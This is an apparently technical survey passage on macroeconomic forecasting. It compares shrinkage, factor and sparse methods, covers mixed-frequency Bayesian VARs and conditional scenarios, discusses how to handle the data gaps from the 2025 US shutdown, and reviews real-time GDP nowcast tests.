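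The forecasts are similar month by month as well as in their average accuracy. At the settings in the table, the correlation between the ridge forecasts and those from ten principal components is 0.93 for production and 0.92 for inflation. With the weakest penalty the correlations fall to 0.62 and 0.68, and with the strongest to 0.48 and 0.33. Since the forecasts are most alike when they are most accurate, the two methods probably succeed for the same reason.

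The penalties fit this explanation. For production, ν = 292 and there are 108 usable months, so *v* is about 2.7. A direction that accounts for a fifth of the variance of the 131 series would get a weight of 0.91, while one that accounts for half a percent would get 0.20. Ridge forecasts are also smoother because the weights fall gradually. For production, the variance of the ridge forecasts is 39% of the variance of the series, compared with 97% for forecasts from ten principal components.

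The correlation between the lasso's forecasts and those from principal components is 0.05 when the lasso selects one variable, 0.85 when it selects ten and 0.44 when it selects 75. The paper gives the same correlations for production and inflation, so one of the two rows is probably a mistake.

The methods also fail together after 1985, when none of the settings in the table beat the random walk. This is consistent with the loss of predictability that D'Agostino and colleagues found. A much stronger ridge penalty did slightly better than the random walk in those years, with relative errors of 0.98 for production and 0.95 for inflation, but mainly because its forecasts were close to the random walk's.

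### Why the lasso keeps changing its mind

A regression on ten series forecasts about as well as one on 131. De Mol and colleagues attribute this to *collinearity*, meaning that the series are so closely related that a few well-chosen ones can stand in for the common factors. Because the series are nearly interchangeable, small changes in the data can also alter which ones the lasso selects.

Take two standardised series, factory employment and factory hours, with a correlation of 0.98. In one estimation window, employment has a correlation of 0.50 with the outcome and hours have a correlation of 0.48. In the next window the two figures are reversed. The coefficients on employment and hours are then:

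| Method | First window | Next window |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.75 and −0.25 | −0.25 and 0.75 |
| Ridge, *v* = 0.5 | 0.22 and 0.18 | 0.18 and 0.22 |
| Lasso, threshold 0.20 | 0.30 and 0 | 0 and 0.30 |

The lasso has replaced its only variable, but its forecast barely changes. If employment is 1.0 standard deviations above its mean and hours are 1.1 above theirs, the lasso forecast rises from 0.30 to 0.33. The ridge forecast stays at about 0.41 or 0.42, and the least-squares forecast rises from 0.47 to 0.57.

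De Mol and colleagues found something similar in the US data when they compared the roughly ten variables that the lasso selected at the start of the test with those it selected at the end. The two lists differed, although the variables generally belonged to the same economic categories. Some were familiar from small VARs, such as commodity prices, money and share prices. Others were series for a single industry or for housing in one region, which few economists would have chosen.

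The paper also suggests that changes in the economy may explain part of this turnover. Either way, it would be a mistake to read the selected variables as the causes of inflation or growth. A central bank that had to explain its forecast would also find the lasso awkward, since the explanation could change from month to month even if the forecast did not.

### Where the equivalence stops

Some factors affect only a few series. Suppose that ten housing series share a factor that accounts for half their variance. Its direction has a variance of 10 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 5.5, and adding fifty price series to the dataset does not raise it. With *v* = 10, ridge regression gives the direction a weight of 0.35, while a principal-components forecast gives it a weight of one or zero, depending on *r*. If the outcome depends mainly on housing, the two forecasts can differ a lot and both can be poor. Both methods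 set these weights without using the outcome. The lasso uses the outcome to select variables, so it can select a housing series even if housing accounts for little of the variation in the dataset.

Leads and lags can create such weak directions. If some series follow the business cycle three months late, the cycle appears in the data as two directions, the cycle now and the cycle three months ago. The theorem still applies if many series respond with each delay, but if only a handful do, a few principal components of the current data may miss the delay. A VAR can still pick it up from the lags of those series.

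The theorem also assumes that nothing specific to the outcome variable is predictable. A large uniform penalty shrinks the coefficients on the variable's own lags as much as those on other variables' lags. This mattered little in De Mol and colleagues' tests, where adding the variable's own past to the principal components did not significantly improve the forecasts. But in D'Agostino and colleagues' tests, employment after 1985 was predictable mainly from its own past, and in that case Litterman's looser prior on own lags should help.

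With few variables, factors and noise are hard to tell apart, so ridge regression and principal components can easily give different forecasts. In the earlier example of three series with correlations of 0.6, the directions have variances of 2.2, 0.4 and 0.4. A ridge penalty of *v* = 0.5 gives them weights of 0.81, 0.44 and 0.44, while one principal component gives them weights of 1, 0 and 0.

The theorem assumes stationary series, so the result does not cover data in levels, which many Bayesian VARs use. In levels, the directions with the most variance mostly reflect trends, so both methods would heavily discount stable relationships such as the ratio of consumption to income. The prior for the long run shrinks less along such combinations.

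Finally, the theorem concerns only central forecasts. Two models can have similar central forecasts but very different probability bands. This happened with Koop's 168-variable VAR when he changed how it treated the error covariances.

### Sparse and dense models

The lasso's success might suggest that only a few variables matter. Statisticians call a model *sparse* if most of its coefficients are zero and *dense* if many predictors each matter a little. Factor models and ridge regression are dense.

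If a few factors drive the data, the best forecasting equation is dense. Suppose the outcome is a factor with variance 1, and each of *n* series equals this factor plus independent noise, also with variance 1. The best coefficient on each series is then 1/(*n* + 1). With ten series it is 0.091, and with a hundred it is 0.0099, yet the hundred series together account for 99% of the factor's variance. *Benign Overfitting in Economic Forecasting via Noise Regularization* (2023) proves more generally that the overall size of the coefficient vector goes to zero as the factors grow stronger. In a sparse model, at least one coefficient stays well away from zero however many series there are.

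Whether a model counts as sparse also depends on how the data are coded. If the outcome depends on the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, the model has one predictor when the dataset lists the gap and two when it lists the rates separately. *The Fragility of Sparsity* (2023) raises this problem for regressions with many control variables. The choice of baseline category for a set of yes-or-no variables does not matter for least squares, but it changes the estimates from methods such as the lasso. Of the papers it surveys, 76% did not report how the controls were coded. Forecasters face the same problem, and some of these coding changes also affect ridge regression.

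Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2017), in *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, tried to let the data decide between sparse and dense models. They used a *spike-and-slab* prior, which combines variable selection with shrinkage:

$$\beta_i \sim \begin{cases} N(0,\ \sigma^2\gamma^2) & \text{with probability } q \\ 0 & \text{with probability } 1-q \end{cases}$$

The "spike" is the exact zero and the "slab" is the normal distribution. The probability *q* controls how many predictors enter the model, γ controls how large their coefficients tend to be, and σ² is the error variance. With *q* = 1, the model is a ridge regression.

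Treating *q* and γ separately is the main point of the design. A method that can only drop variables has to drop many of them to avoid overfitting, whether or not they matter. Here the model can keep them and shrink their coefficients instead. The prior for *q* is flat between 0 and 1, and so is the prior for the share of the outcome's variance that the predictors explain,

$$R^2 = \frac{qk\gamma^2}{qk\gamma^2 + 1}$$

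where *k* is the number of standardised predictors. Suppose *k* is 130 and the predictors explain half the variance. If all of them matter, γ must be 0.088. If only a tenth of them do, it must be 0.28. The prior treats both cases as plausible.

Tests on artificial data suggested that the method can tell whether few or many predictors matter. Giannone and colleagues generated 200 observations with 100 predictors, of which 5, 10 or all 100 had an effect. The estimated share of predictors with an effect was usually close to the true share, but it tended to be too low when the predictors explained only 5% of the variance. The lasso was reasonably accurate only when few predictors mattered and they explained much of the variance. It left out far too many predictors when all 100 mattered.

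They then applied the model to six well-known datasets. In the version of January 2021, the most probable values of *q* are:

| Outcome | Possible predictors | Observations | Most probable *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly growth of US industrial production | 130 | 659 | about 0.23 |
| Long-run growth of 90 countries | 60 | 90 | 1 |
| Yearly return on US shares above Treasury bills | 16 | 68 | 1, but nearly flat |
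| Monthly returns of individual US shares | 144 | about 1.4 million | between 0 and 1 |
| Changes in murder rates across US states | 284 | 576 | close to 0 |
| US court rulings on taking private property | 138 | 312 | 1 |

Only the murder data clearly favoured a sparse model. The square of income appeared in 65% of the models drawn from the posterior distribution, and hardly any other predictor appeared regularly.

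For industrial production, a *q* of 0.23 implies about 30 predictors out of 130, which looks fairly sparse. But different posterior draws included different series, and no series was excluded from nearly all of them. The data gave some information about how many predictors to use but much less about which ones. Collinearity is a likely reason, as with the lasso's changing selections.

Giannone and colleagues call the apparent success of small models an "illusion of sparsity". If a researcher sets a low *q*, some predictors stand out more, but largely because the prior has ruled out larger models.

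They also tested forecasts. For industrial production, they estimated the model on data up to December 1969, forecast the months of 1970, then added a year of data and repeated this 45 times. Averaging over all the models, weighted by their posterior probability, generally worked better than averaging only over models with at most five or ten predictors. The murder data were again the exception. Picking one small model instead of averaging usually made the forecasts worse still. Various versions of the lasso beat the full average in a few cases, but only slightly.

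For industrial production, the squared errors of the averaged forecasts were still 25% larger than those of the best individual model the researchers could find after the fact. Nobody could have identified that model in advance, so it was not a realistic alternative to averaging. But it shows that a good small model may exist even when forecasters cannot identify it from the data in time.

### How far the answer depends on the prior

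Fava and Lopes (2020), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*, re-examined five of the six datasets and concluded that the spike-and-slab prior itself favours dense models. A coefficient of 0.001 fits the data almost as well as a coefficient of zero, so the model can include a useless predictor in many draws as long as its coefficient stays close to zero. In the cross-country growth data, for example, one predictor appeared in 62% of the draws, but its coefficient was as likely to be positive as negative.

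To test this, Fava and Lopes added two series of random numbers to each dataset. The model included them in 56% and 55% of the draws for cross-country growth, and in 71% and 48% for the yearly return on shares. For industrial production, the figures were 12% and 21%, compared with a most probable *q* of 0.23, so pure noise entered the model not much less often than a typical economic series. However, they generated only one pair of random series for each dataset, so the exact percentages mean little.

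Their other main change was to replace the normal slab with a Student-*t* distribution, which has longer tails. A normal slab wide enough for one large coefficient makes moderate ones common too. With longer tails, the model can allow a few large coefficients without assuming that the rest are substantial. With the longest tails they tried, only seven of the 130 predictors of industrial production appeared in more than half the draws. For the court rulings, the number fell from 106 to 30 of 138.

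Fava and Lopes present this as evidence that the original method is not robust, but say it does not contradict the original conclusion. They agree that economists should not assume sparsity without evidence. Their criticism of the estimated number of relevant predictors is convincing. It does less to weaken the case for dense forecasts, because they did not test whether the seven-variable pattern would have predicted production better.

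*Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2025) is later work from one side of the dispute and uses only dense models. Domenico Giannone co-wrote it, the 2008 paper and the spike-and-slab study. The researchers used 130 series to forecast the distribution of US unemployment changes with neural networks and ridge penalties. They chose the settings on forecasts for 1980–1999 and tested them on later years. Shrinkage proved essential, while allowing for nonlinear effects helped only a little. They left out the lasso and other sparse methods on the grounds that earlier evidence did not favour them, so the comparison cannot settle whether dense or sparse models are better.

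Gruber and Kastner (2022), in *Forecasting macroeconomic data with Bayesian VARs*, made a more direct comparison with 21 quarterly US series. They measured how sparse each prior was and how sparse the resulting estimates were, and the priors ranked in much the same order on both measures. Minnesota priors led to the densest estimates, and global-local priors, such as the horseshoe, led to sparser ones. The sparsity of the estimated coefficients may therefore reflect the prior rather than the data.

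Forecasts provide a better test. With four lags, estimating the tightness of a Minnesota prior from the data raised the total log predictive score by 18 points over a version with fixed tightness. The ordinary horseshoe scored 39 points less than the fixed version. But when Gruber and Kastner gave the horseshoe separate global scales for own lags and other variables' lags at each lag length, it scored 54 points more than the fixed version. Much of the horseshoe's weakness in macroeconomic forecasting therefore seems to come from lacking these distinctions, which are built into the Minnesota prior, rather than from sparsity itself.

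The advantage of the sparser priors varied over time. Before the financial crisis of 2007–2008, the Minnesota prior with estimated tightness was very competitive, and only the grouped horseshoe matched it. After the crisis, the grouped global-local priors performed much better than the Minnesota prior.

The grouped horseshoe may be preferable when it is unclear whether the true model is sparse or dense. In simulations with 200 observations and a sparse true model, its typical error in the coefficients was 57% smaller than that of the Minnesota prior with estimated tightness. When the true model was dense, its error was only 5% larger.

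## Combining monthly and quarterly data in one VAR

The VARs compared so far each used data of a single frequency. The 2010 experiment with 131 monthly series left out GDP, while Koop forecast GDP from quarterly data. Quarterly data are a poor basis for a nowcast. In the earlier example of 5 October 2026, a quarterly VAR would have ignored industrial production for July and August, because September's figure, needed for the third-quarter average, was not yet available.

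Factor models solve this with the Kalman filter, which skips whatever is missing. A VAR can use the same filter to make forecasts, but the forecaster first has to estimate thousands of coefficients from a dataset full of gaps. Cimadomo and colleagues describe three ways to do this and apply each to the same 18 US variables. The table groups the variables by how many days after the end of the month or quarter they normally come out:

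| Days | Monthly series | Quarterly series |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | federal funds rate, credit spread | |
| 3 | purchasing managers' survey, index of policy uncertainty | |
| 7 | employment, unemployment rate, weekly hours | |
| 17–18 | industrial production, consumer prices | |
| 26–27 | business loans, housing starts | |
| 28 | | GDP, investment, GDP deflator, hourly pay |
| 30 | consumption, consumption prices, disposable income | |

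The credit spread is the gap between the yields on medium-grade corporate bonds and ten-year government bonds. The data start in October 1986, and most variables are in log levels.

### State space: drawing the missing months

The first method treats GDP as a monthly series with most of its values missing. The model is an ordinary monthly VAR,

$$X_t = A_0 + A_1X_{t-1} + \dots + A_{17}X_{t-17} + e_t$$

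in which $X_t$ contains all 18 variables, including the monthly values of GDP that nobody observes. The missing values and the coefficients each depend on the other, so the method uses a Gibbs sampler, like the New York Fed's factor model:

1. Draw a smooth curve through the quarterly figures to get a provisional monthly dataset, and use it to set the prior. Start with the coefficients at their prior means.
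2. Given the coefficients, draw all the missing values at random from their distribution given the published figures. A *simulation smoother*, a version of the Kalman filter that returns random draws instead of a best estimate, does this.
3. Given the completed dataset, draw the tightness of the prior and then the coefficients, as if every figure were real.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times.

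Because the missing values differ from draw to draw, the final probability bands include the uncertainty about them.

The draws also have to agree with the published quarterly figures. Cimadomo and colleagues assign each quarterly figure to the last month of its quarter and treat the other two months as missing. Other versions require the three months to average to the quarterly figure. Chan, Poon and Zhu (2023), in *High-Dimensional Conditionally Gaussian State Space Models with Missing Data*, impose such a requirement by correcting an unrestricted draw. For a single quarter, their correction for month *i* is

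$$y_i = u_i + \frac{\text{Cov}(u_i, \bar{u})}{\text{Var}(\bar{u})}\,(z - \bar{u})$$

where $u_i$ is the unrestricted draw, $\bar{u}$ is the average of the three draws and $z$ is the published figure. Suppose the draws for an index of GDP are 100.2, 100.4 and 100.9, which average 100.5, and the published figure is 100.8. If the three months are equally uncertain and unrelated, each goes up by 0.3. If the third month has four times the variance of the others, the corrections are 0.15, 0.15 and 0.60. The average is 100.8 either way, but the least certain month absorbs most of the difference.

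The main drawback is computing time, because step 2 goes through the whole dataset in every repetition. A standard Kalman filter for this model tracks 18 variables at 17 lags, or 306 quantities, and the work grows roughly with the cube of that number. Schorfheide and Song reduced this work in *Real-Time Forecasting With a Mixed-Frequency VAR* (2015). They noticed that most of the filter's computing time goes to estimating monthly series that are already known, so their sampler treats only the quarterly variables as unknown. With four quarterly variables, each at the current month and 17 lags, that leaves 72 quantities and cuts the work by a factor of about 77.

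### Faster algorithms for larger systems

Schorfheide and Song's shortcut works only while every monthly series is complete. At the ragged edge, the last two months of the sample, their sampler goes back to the full list of unknowns even if only one series is missing. This hardly matters in a small model, but with 120 variables those two months can take up most of the computing time.

Ankargren and Jonéus (2019), in *Simulation smoothing for nowcasting with large mixed-frequency VARs*, add only the series that are missing in each month. On artificial data with a ragged edge like that of FRED-MD, about 120 variables and six lags, 5,000 draws took roughly one hour, compared with more than three hours using the older method. The gain increases with the number of lags. Going from three lags to 12 raised the time per draw from 0.8 to 1.1 seconds with their method and from 1.1 to 14.1 seconds with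 the older one. Given the same random numbers, the two methods produce identical draws, so the faster one is just as accurate.

Chan and colleagues do without the Kalman filter altogether. Given the coefficients, all the missing values in the dataset have a joint normal distribution:

$$y^m \mid y^o \sim N(\mu,\ K^{-1}), \qquad K = G'\Sigma^{-1}G$$

Here $y^m$ contains the missing values, $y^o$ the observed values, Σ the error variances and covariances of all the months, and $G$ the VAR coefficients that multiply the missing values. The matrix $K$ may have thousands of rows, but nearly all its entries are zero because the VAR directly links each month only to the few months within its lags. Software for sparse matrices can therefore draw all the missing values in one step.

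They timed 15,000 draws for models with 300 months of artificial data and five lags:

| Monthly series | Quarterly series | Chan and colleagues | Schorfheide and Song | Standard filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.6 minutes | 5 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 15 | 1 | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 61 minutes |
| 5 | 5 | 4 minutes | 24 minutes | 23 minutes |
| 15 | 5 | 35 minutes | 51 minutes | 106 minutes |

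The first column of times is for the version that allows a tiny error in matching the quarterly figures. The advantage over Schorfheide and Song's sampler shrinks as monthly series are added, because most of the time then goes to drawing the coefficients, which no method for missing data can speed up. The new method is most useful when many values are missing. Chan and colleagues used it to estimate weekly GDP from 16 weekly series, five monthly ones and quarterly GDP.

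Eraker and colleagues also use a Gibbs sampler in *Bayesian mixed frequency VARs* (2015), but draw the missing values one period at a time. This is simpler to program, but successive draws tend to be similar, so the sampler usually needs more of them. In *Computationally efficient inference in large Bayesian mixed frequency VARs*, Gefang, Koop and Poon (2020) replace random sampling with *variational Bayes*, which searches a family of simple distributions for the one closest to the true posterior. They report that the approximation was accurate and much faster in two applications with large models. But variational methods often understate uncertainty, so a forecaster who needs reliable probability bands should check them against a slower sampler.

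### Blocking: one monthly series as three quarterly ones

The second method avoids missing months during estimation by making the whole model quarterly. It splits each monthly series into three, one for each month of the quarter. Employment becomes "employment in the first month", "employment in the second month" and "employment in the third month". For a quarterly variable $y$ and a monthly variable $x$, the third quarter of 2026 is the single observation

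$$Y_{Q3} = \big(y_{Q3},\ x_{July},\ x_{August},\ x_{September}\big)$$

The four quarterly and 14 monthly variables become 4 + 3 × 14 = 46 series. With five quarterly lags, each equation has 46 × 5 + 1 = 231 coefficients, and the whole system has 10,626. There are only about 120 quarters of data, so least squares cannot estimate the coefficients, and the estimates depend heavily on the prior. Once the prior is set, the model can be estimated with the same fast formulas as an ordinary Bayesian VAR. The forecaster then runs the Kalman filter once for each draw of the coefficients to fill in the current quarter.

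Because July, August and September belong to the same observation, July's employment figure affects the GDP nowcast through the correlation between their forecast errors. Suppose the model expects GDP to grow by 0.5%, with a standard error of 0.6 percentage points. Its forecast of July employment has a standard error of 0.2%, and the correlation between the two errors is 0.5. If July employment turns out 0.2% above the forecast, the nowcast becomes

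$$0.5 + 0.5 \times \frac{0.6}{0.2} \times 0.2 = 0.8$$

and its standard error falls from 0.60 to 0.52.

Treating each month of the quarter as a separate series makes the model more flexible than a monthly VAR, since July and September employment can have different relationships with GDP. But the usual prior does not suit this model very well, because it assumes that each series stays close to its value one quarter earlier. The prior forecast for July employment is therefore April's figure, even though June's is already known. The data can correct this, but a prior that started from June's figure would probably need less correction.

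Blocking is also impractical for weekly data. With 13 weeks to a quarter, the 22 variables behind the weekly GDP estimates would become 16 × 13 + 5 × 3 + 1 = 224 series. The number of weeks in a month or quarter also varies, which the state-space method can handle much more easily.

### The cube root: a monthly model from a quarterly one

Many central banks already have a quarterly VAR that they trust. The third method keeps it and works out which monthly model would produce the same behaviour from quarter to quarter. With one variable and one lag, the quarterly model might be

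$$y_q = 0.729\,y_{q-1} + \varepsilon_q$$

where $y$ is measured from its mean. Since 0.9³ = 0.729, a variable that keeps 90% of its deviation each month keeps 72.9% over a quarter. The monthly model is therefore

$$y_t = 0.9\,y_{t-1} + \nu_t$$

The quarterly error combines three monthly errors, $\nu_t + 0.9\nu_{t-1} + 0.81\nu_{t-2}$, so its variance is 1 + 0.81 + 0.656 = 2.47 times that of a monthly error.

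Suppose the variable was 2.0 above its mean in June. The quarterly model predicts 1.46 for September and cannot update that forecast until the quarter ends. The monthly model makes the same prediction in June, but if July's value is 2.3 instead of the expected 1.8, it raises the September forecast to 0.81 × 2.3 = 1.86.

With many variables and lags, the coefficients form a matrix Φ, and the monthly matrix has to satisfy $\Phi_m^3 = \Phi$. Cimadomo and colleagues write Φ as $VDV^{-1}$, where the diagonal matrix $D$ contains the eigenvalues, which describe how fast different combinations of the variables fade and whether they oscillate. The monthly matrix is then

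$$\Phi_m = V D^{1/3} V^{-1}$$

A real eigenvalue such as 0.729 has only one real cube root, but a combination that moves in cycles has a pair of complex eigenvalues, and each pair has three possible cube roots. For example, a cycle that lasts six quarters turns through 60 degrees per quarter. Each month it could turn through 20 degrees, which gives a cycle of 18 months. It could also turn through 140 degrees, or 100 degrees in the opposite direction, which gives cycles of 2.6 and 3.6 months. All three look the same when observed only every third month, just as a fast-turning wheel can appear to turn slowly on film.

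With ten complex pairs there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 candidate monthly models. Cimadomo and colleagues choose the root that oscillates least for each pair, here the 18-month cycle. This assumption is sensible, since few economists think business cycles can be as short as ten weeks. Testing it requires monthly data, because the Kalman filter can then calculate how probable those data are under each candidate. In the cases that Cimadomo and colleagues checked, the least oscillating candidate was also the most probable.

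Another weakness of the method is that each month can depend on only one month from each earlier quarter (one, four, seven, ten and 13 months ago). The forecaster also has to replace each monthly series with its average over the latest three months, so that September's value matches the third-quarter average. Because successive averages overlap, the monthly model is slightly wrong for variables such as output, though earlier work cited by Cimadomo and colleagues found the error to be small.

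For the 18 variables, the models compare as follows:

| | State space | Blocking | Cube root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the estimated VAR | monthly | quarterly | quarterly |
| Series | 18 | 46 | 18 |
| Lags | 17 months | 5 quarters | 5 quarters |
| Coefficients per equation | 307 | 231 | 91 |
| Coefficients in all | 5,526 | 10,626 | 1,638 |
| Periods for estimation, 1986 to early 2018 | about 360 | about 120 | about 120 |
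| Draws missing months during estimation | yes | no | no |

The three methods nowcast GDP about equally well, so the choice between them depends mostly on convenience. The cube root method suits an institution that already has an established quarterly model. The state-space method takes the most computing, but it is the best at handling unusual frequencies and gaps in the data.

### MIDAS regressions

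Forecasters who want only GDP can skip the VAR. A *MIDAS regression* (short for mixed-data sampling) explains quarterly growth $g$ directly by the latest monthly values of an indicator:

$$g_q = \alpha + \beta\sum_{k=0}^{K} w_k\,x_{t-k} + \varepsilon_q, \qquad w_k = \frac{e^{\theta_1 k + \theta_2 k^2}}{\sum_{j=0}^{K} e^{\theta_1 j + \theta_2 j^2}}$$

The weights $w_k$ follow a curve with only two parameters, so 12 monthly lags require four coefficients in all instead of 13. If $\theta_1$ = −0.5 and $\theta_2$ = 0, the weights on three months of data are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, starting with the latest month.

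A MIDAS regression is quick to estimate and doesn't require a model of the monthly indicators. But it forecasts one variable at one horizon, and the forecaster normally needs a different regression whenever another month of data arrives. Using dozens of indicators also brings back the problem of too many coefficients. Researchers later extended the approach to VARs, producing models much like the blocked VAR.

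### Nowcasts and scenarios as conditional forecasts

Once the coefficients are available, a nowcast is a *conditional forecast*, the distribution of this quarter's GDP given every figure published so far. A *scenario* is the same calculation with assumed figures. In the blocking example, the nowcast rose from 0.5% to 0.8% because July employment was 0.2% above the forecast. An economist who assumed in June that July employment would be that strong would also get 0.8%. The scenario's estimated effect is the difference between the two forecasts, 0.3 percentage points.

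Bańbura, Giannone and Lenza (2014), in *Conditional forecasts and scenario analysis with vector autoregressions for large cross-sections*, made conditional forecasting practical for large models. They enter the assumed values into the dataset as if they were already published, treat all other future values as missing, and use the simulation smoother to draw the missing values. The older method, by Waggoner and Zha, finds the shocks for all future quarters at once, subject to the assumptions. With 26 variables and 64 quarters, it decomposes a matrix with 26 × 64 = 1,664 rows. The Kalman filter, which the smoother uses, works quarter by quarter. With five lags, its largest matrix has only 156 rows, however long the scenario lasts.

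They applied the method to 26 quarterly series, mostly for the euro area, from 1995 to 2012. In one scenario, world GDP is 0.1% higher than expected in the next quarter. Euro area output and trade then rise for about a year before falling back, consumer prices peak after about a year, and short-term interest rates rise temporarily. Two Bayesian VARs, one in levels and one in changes, and a dynamic factor model with three factors gave similar results for every variable except the broad money supply. The theorem linking shrinkage and factor models concerns ordinary forecasts of stationary data, so these results are useful evidence that the similarity extends to scenarios.

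In a second exercise, they estimated the models on data up to 2007 and gave them only the actual paths of GDP, consumer prices and the short-term interest rate for 1997–2012. The models reproduced most of the other 23 series fairly well, although wages, government consumption and the exchange rate were among the exceptions. After 2008, credit and money grew much more slowly than the models predicted, so the relationship between lending and the rest of the economy seems to have changed in the financial crisis. Conditional forecasts can therefore also test whether old relationships still hold.

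#### The interest rate of late 2008

Cimadomo and colleagues used a conditional forecast to estimate how low the federal funds rate should have gone in the fourth quarter of 2008, when it first reached its floor near zero. They left the actual rate for that quarter out of the models' data but included everything else available in each week of 2008. The resulting "shadow" rate is what the Federal Reserve's past behaviour would imply for such an economy. A VAR does not impose the floor, so the estimate can be negative. Central bankers read a negative rate as a sign that the economy needs other kinds of stimulus.

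The mixed-frequency VAR indicated very low rates much earlier in the year than a quarterly VAR with the same variables, though the quarterly VAR eventually gave the same warning. The mixed-frequency estimates also varied more from week to week. Cimadomo and colleagues argue that these movements were not just noise, because the same model nowcasts GDP well. This evidence is indirect because accurate GDP nowcasts do not guarantee an accurate shadow rate, and the true shadow rate is unobservable. A single episode also cannot show how often the model would have given a false alarm.

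#### The New York Fed's large VAR

Crump, Eusepi and colleagues (2021) built a model around such scenarios in *A Large Bayesian VAR of the United States Economy*. It has five lags and 31 quarterly variables, chosen mainly from those that the Federal Reserve's staff forecast before policy meetings. The model uses a monthly series only once data for the whole quarter are available, so it is not a mixed-frequency VAR. Crump and colleagues acknowledge that this puts it at a disadvantage in forecasting the current quarter and suggest adding the methods of Cimadomo and colleagues.

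One of their examples shows how easily a scenario can mislead. They raised the two-year government bond yield by 0.25 percentage points in the next quarter and left everything else free. GDP rose at first and unemployment fell. Yields usually rise when the economy is strong, so a strong economy is the most likely explanation for the assumed rise, and the result doesn't mean that higher borrowing costs stimulate the economy. In a second version, they held output, prices and employment at their original forecasts for that first quarter. GDP then fell in the following quarters and share prices dropped, as economists expect when a central bank tightens policy. This version shows the effect of policy only if the central bank caused the remaining unexpected rise in yields.

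Crump and colleagues also studied the market turmoil of summer 2015, when share prices, oil and other commodities fell. When they gave the model the actual financial and commodity prices for the third quarter, unemployment peaked 0.4 percentage points above the original forecast. When they left out oil and other commodities, it peaked 0.5 points above, and GDP took three years to recover instead of two. They conclude that cheaper oil reduced the damage to the economy. The comparison probably understates this effect, because when the oil price is left out, the model fills in the most likely price given the turmoil, which may also be lower.

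A scenario for the US tax cuts of 2017 depends even more on outside assumptions. Weak growth also reduces tax revenue, so Crump and colleagues had to separate the effect of the new law from that of the business cycle by assuming how strongly revenue responds to the income and profits being taxed. If revenue rises by 2% for each 1% increase in that base, the tax cuts raise GDP by 1.25% after three years, with a standard deviation of 0.59 points. If it rises by only 1%, the estimate is 0.31%, with a standard deviation of 0.71 points, which is hardly distinguishable from zero.

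All these calculations assume that people and policymakers respond as they did in the past. Crump and colleagues therefore recommend the model for modest policy changes. For large, lasting changes, they prefer models that explicitly describe economic behaviour.

Crump and colleagues use *entropic tilting* to include an outside opinion in a forecast without treating it as certain. The method reweights the simulated forecasts as little as possible to satisfy a condition, such as a median inflation rate of 2% in three years. If 600 of 1,000 simulations have inflation above 2%, tilting gives those 600 half of the total weight and the remaining 400 the other half. Inflation can still be above or below 2%, and the new weights also shift the forecasts of all other variables.

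### The missing releases of autumn 2025

The US government shutdown of autumn 2025 delayed the third-quarter GDP estimate and left the 18-variable dataset permanently without October figures for unemployment and consumer prices. In mid-December, a forecaster nowcasting the fourth quarter had GDP figures only through the second quarter.

The late GDP estimate is easier to handle because all three methods can forecast the third and fourth quarters together, so the nowcast of the fourth reflects the uncertainty about the third. The permanent gap is harder because it remains in the dataset each time a forecaster re-estimates the model.

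The state-space method draws the missing October unemployment rate as it does any other unobserved value. Suppose a series follows a random walk with monthly shocks of 0.15 points and stands at 4.0% in the month before the missing one. The best estimate is then 4.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.15. If the next month's figure is 4.2%, the estimate rises to 4.1% and its standard deviation falls to 0.11. Data on the other 17 variables reduce the uncertainty further. Chan and colleagues' method also lets the forecaster add an outside estimate as a noisy observation. If a private survey put the missing figure at 4.3%, with a typical error of 0.11, the combined estimate would be 4.2%.

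The shutdown undoes some of the gains in speed. As published, Schorfheide and Song's sampler uses its fast form only up to the last month before the first gap in any monthly series, which is now permanently September 2025. By December 2026 it would be using the slow form for more than a year of data instead of the usual month or two. Ankargren and Jonéus designed their algorithm for series that stay missing until the end of the sample, so it would need a small change to handle a series that is missing for one month and then resumes. Chan and colleagues' method needs no change because it works with any pattern of gaps.

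The missing October values cause more trouble for blocking. October is the first month of a quarter, so two of the 46 series have no value for the fourth quarter of 2025. Standard formulas need complete rows, and with five lags that quarter appears in six rows, the last of which is for the first quarter of 2027. The forecaster has to drop all six rows, fill in the October values some other way, or draw them repeatedly as the state-space method does. Drawing them repeatedly gives up the main advantage of blocking.

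The cube-root method has the same problem when it estimates its quarterly VAR, unless the forecaster is willing to average only November and December. If October is missing, the three-month averages for October, November and December are also missing, because all three include October.

Dropping the two affected series would be simpler but risky. Chan and colleagues estimated a factor model on FRED-MD and found that using only the series without gaps could distort the factors.

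These methods all also assume that the missing month followed the usual patterns. That is doubtful during a shutdown, because furloughed federal employees normally count as unemployed. The true unemployment rate may have jumped in October and fallen back soon afterwards, and an estimate based mainly on September and November would miss most of the jump.

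## Bayesian VARs and factor models compared on real forecasts

In real time, mixed-frequency BVARs have nowcast US GDP about as accurately as the New York Fed's factor model. The most accurate model has varied in tests on other economies, targets and horizons, and much of the disagreement comes from how researchers designed the tests.

### The real-time contest of 2005 to 2018

The most direct comparison is by Cimadomo and colleagues. For every Friday from January 2005 to March 2018, they reconstructed their 18-variable dataset as it stood that day and nowcast GDP growth with each of their three mixed-frequency BVARs. They mainly compared these nowcasts with the New York Fed Staff Nowcast, whose past values they took from the bank's website. They also included an autoregression, which predicts GDP from its own last two values, and a BVAR that uses quarterly versions of the same 18 variables.

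At the start of a quarter, all six methods were about equally accurate. By the middle of the second month, the two quarterly models were clearly less accurate, because the others were already using surveys, job figures and output data for the current quarter. The quarterly BVAR partly caught up in week 14, when the quarter was over and its survey and financial averages were complete. The mixed-frequency BVARs' nowcasts stayed close to the Staff Nowcast in accuracy and were highly correlated with it.

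Cimadomo and colleagues graph the errors on a scale from 1.6 to 2.6 percentage points of annualised growth. These errors are large, though later revisions to GDP often are too.

The state-space BVAR had an unusually large error in week 5, which came from just two quarters, the first and second of 2009. A few bad quarters can easily raise a model's overall error. If a model typically misses by 2 points, two misses of 6 points raise its root mean squared error over 53 quarters from 2.0 to about 2.3.

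A test of 53 quarters in one country, with one recession, also cannot detect small differences in accuracy. If two models' errors are normally distributed, independent from quarter to quarter and have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, their root mean squared errors must differ by about 16% for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The finding that the methods were equally accurate therefore means only that neither was much better.

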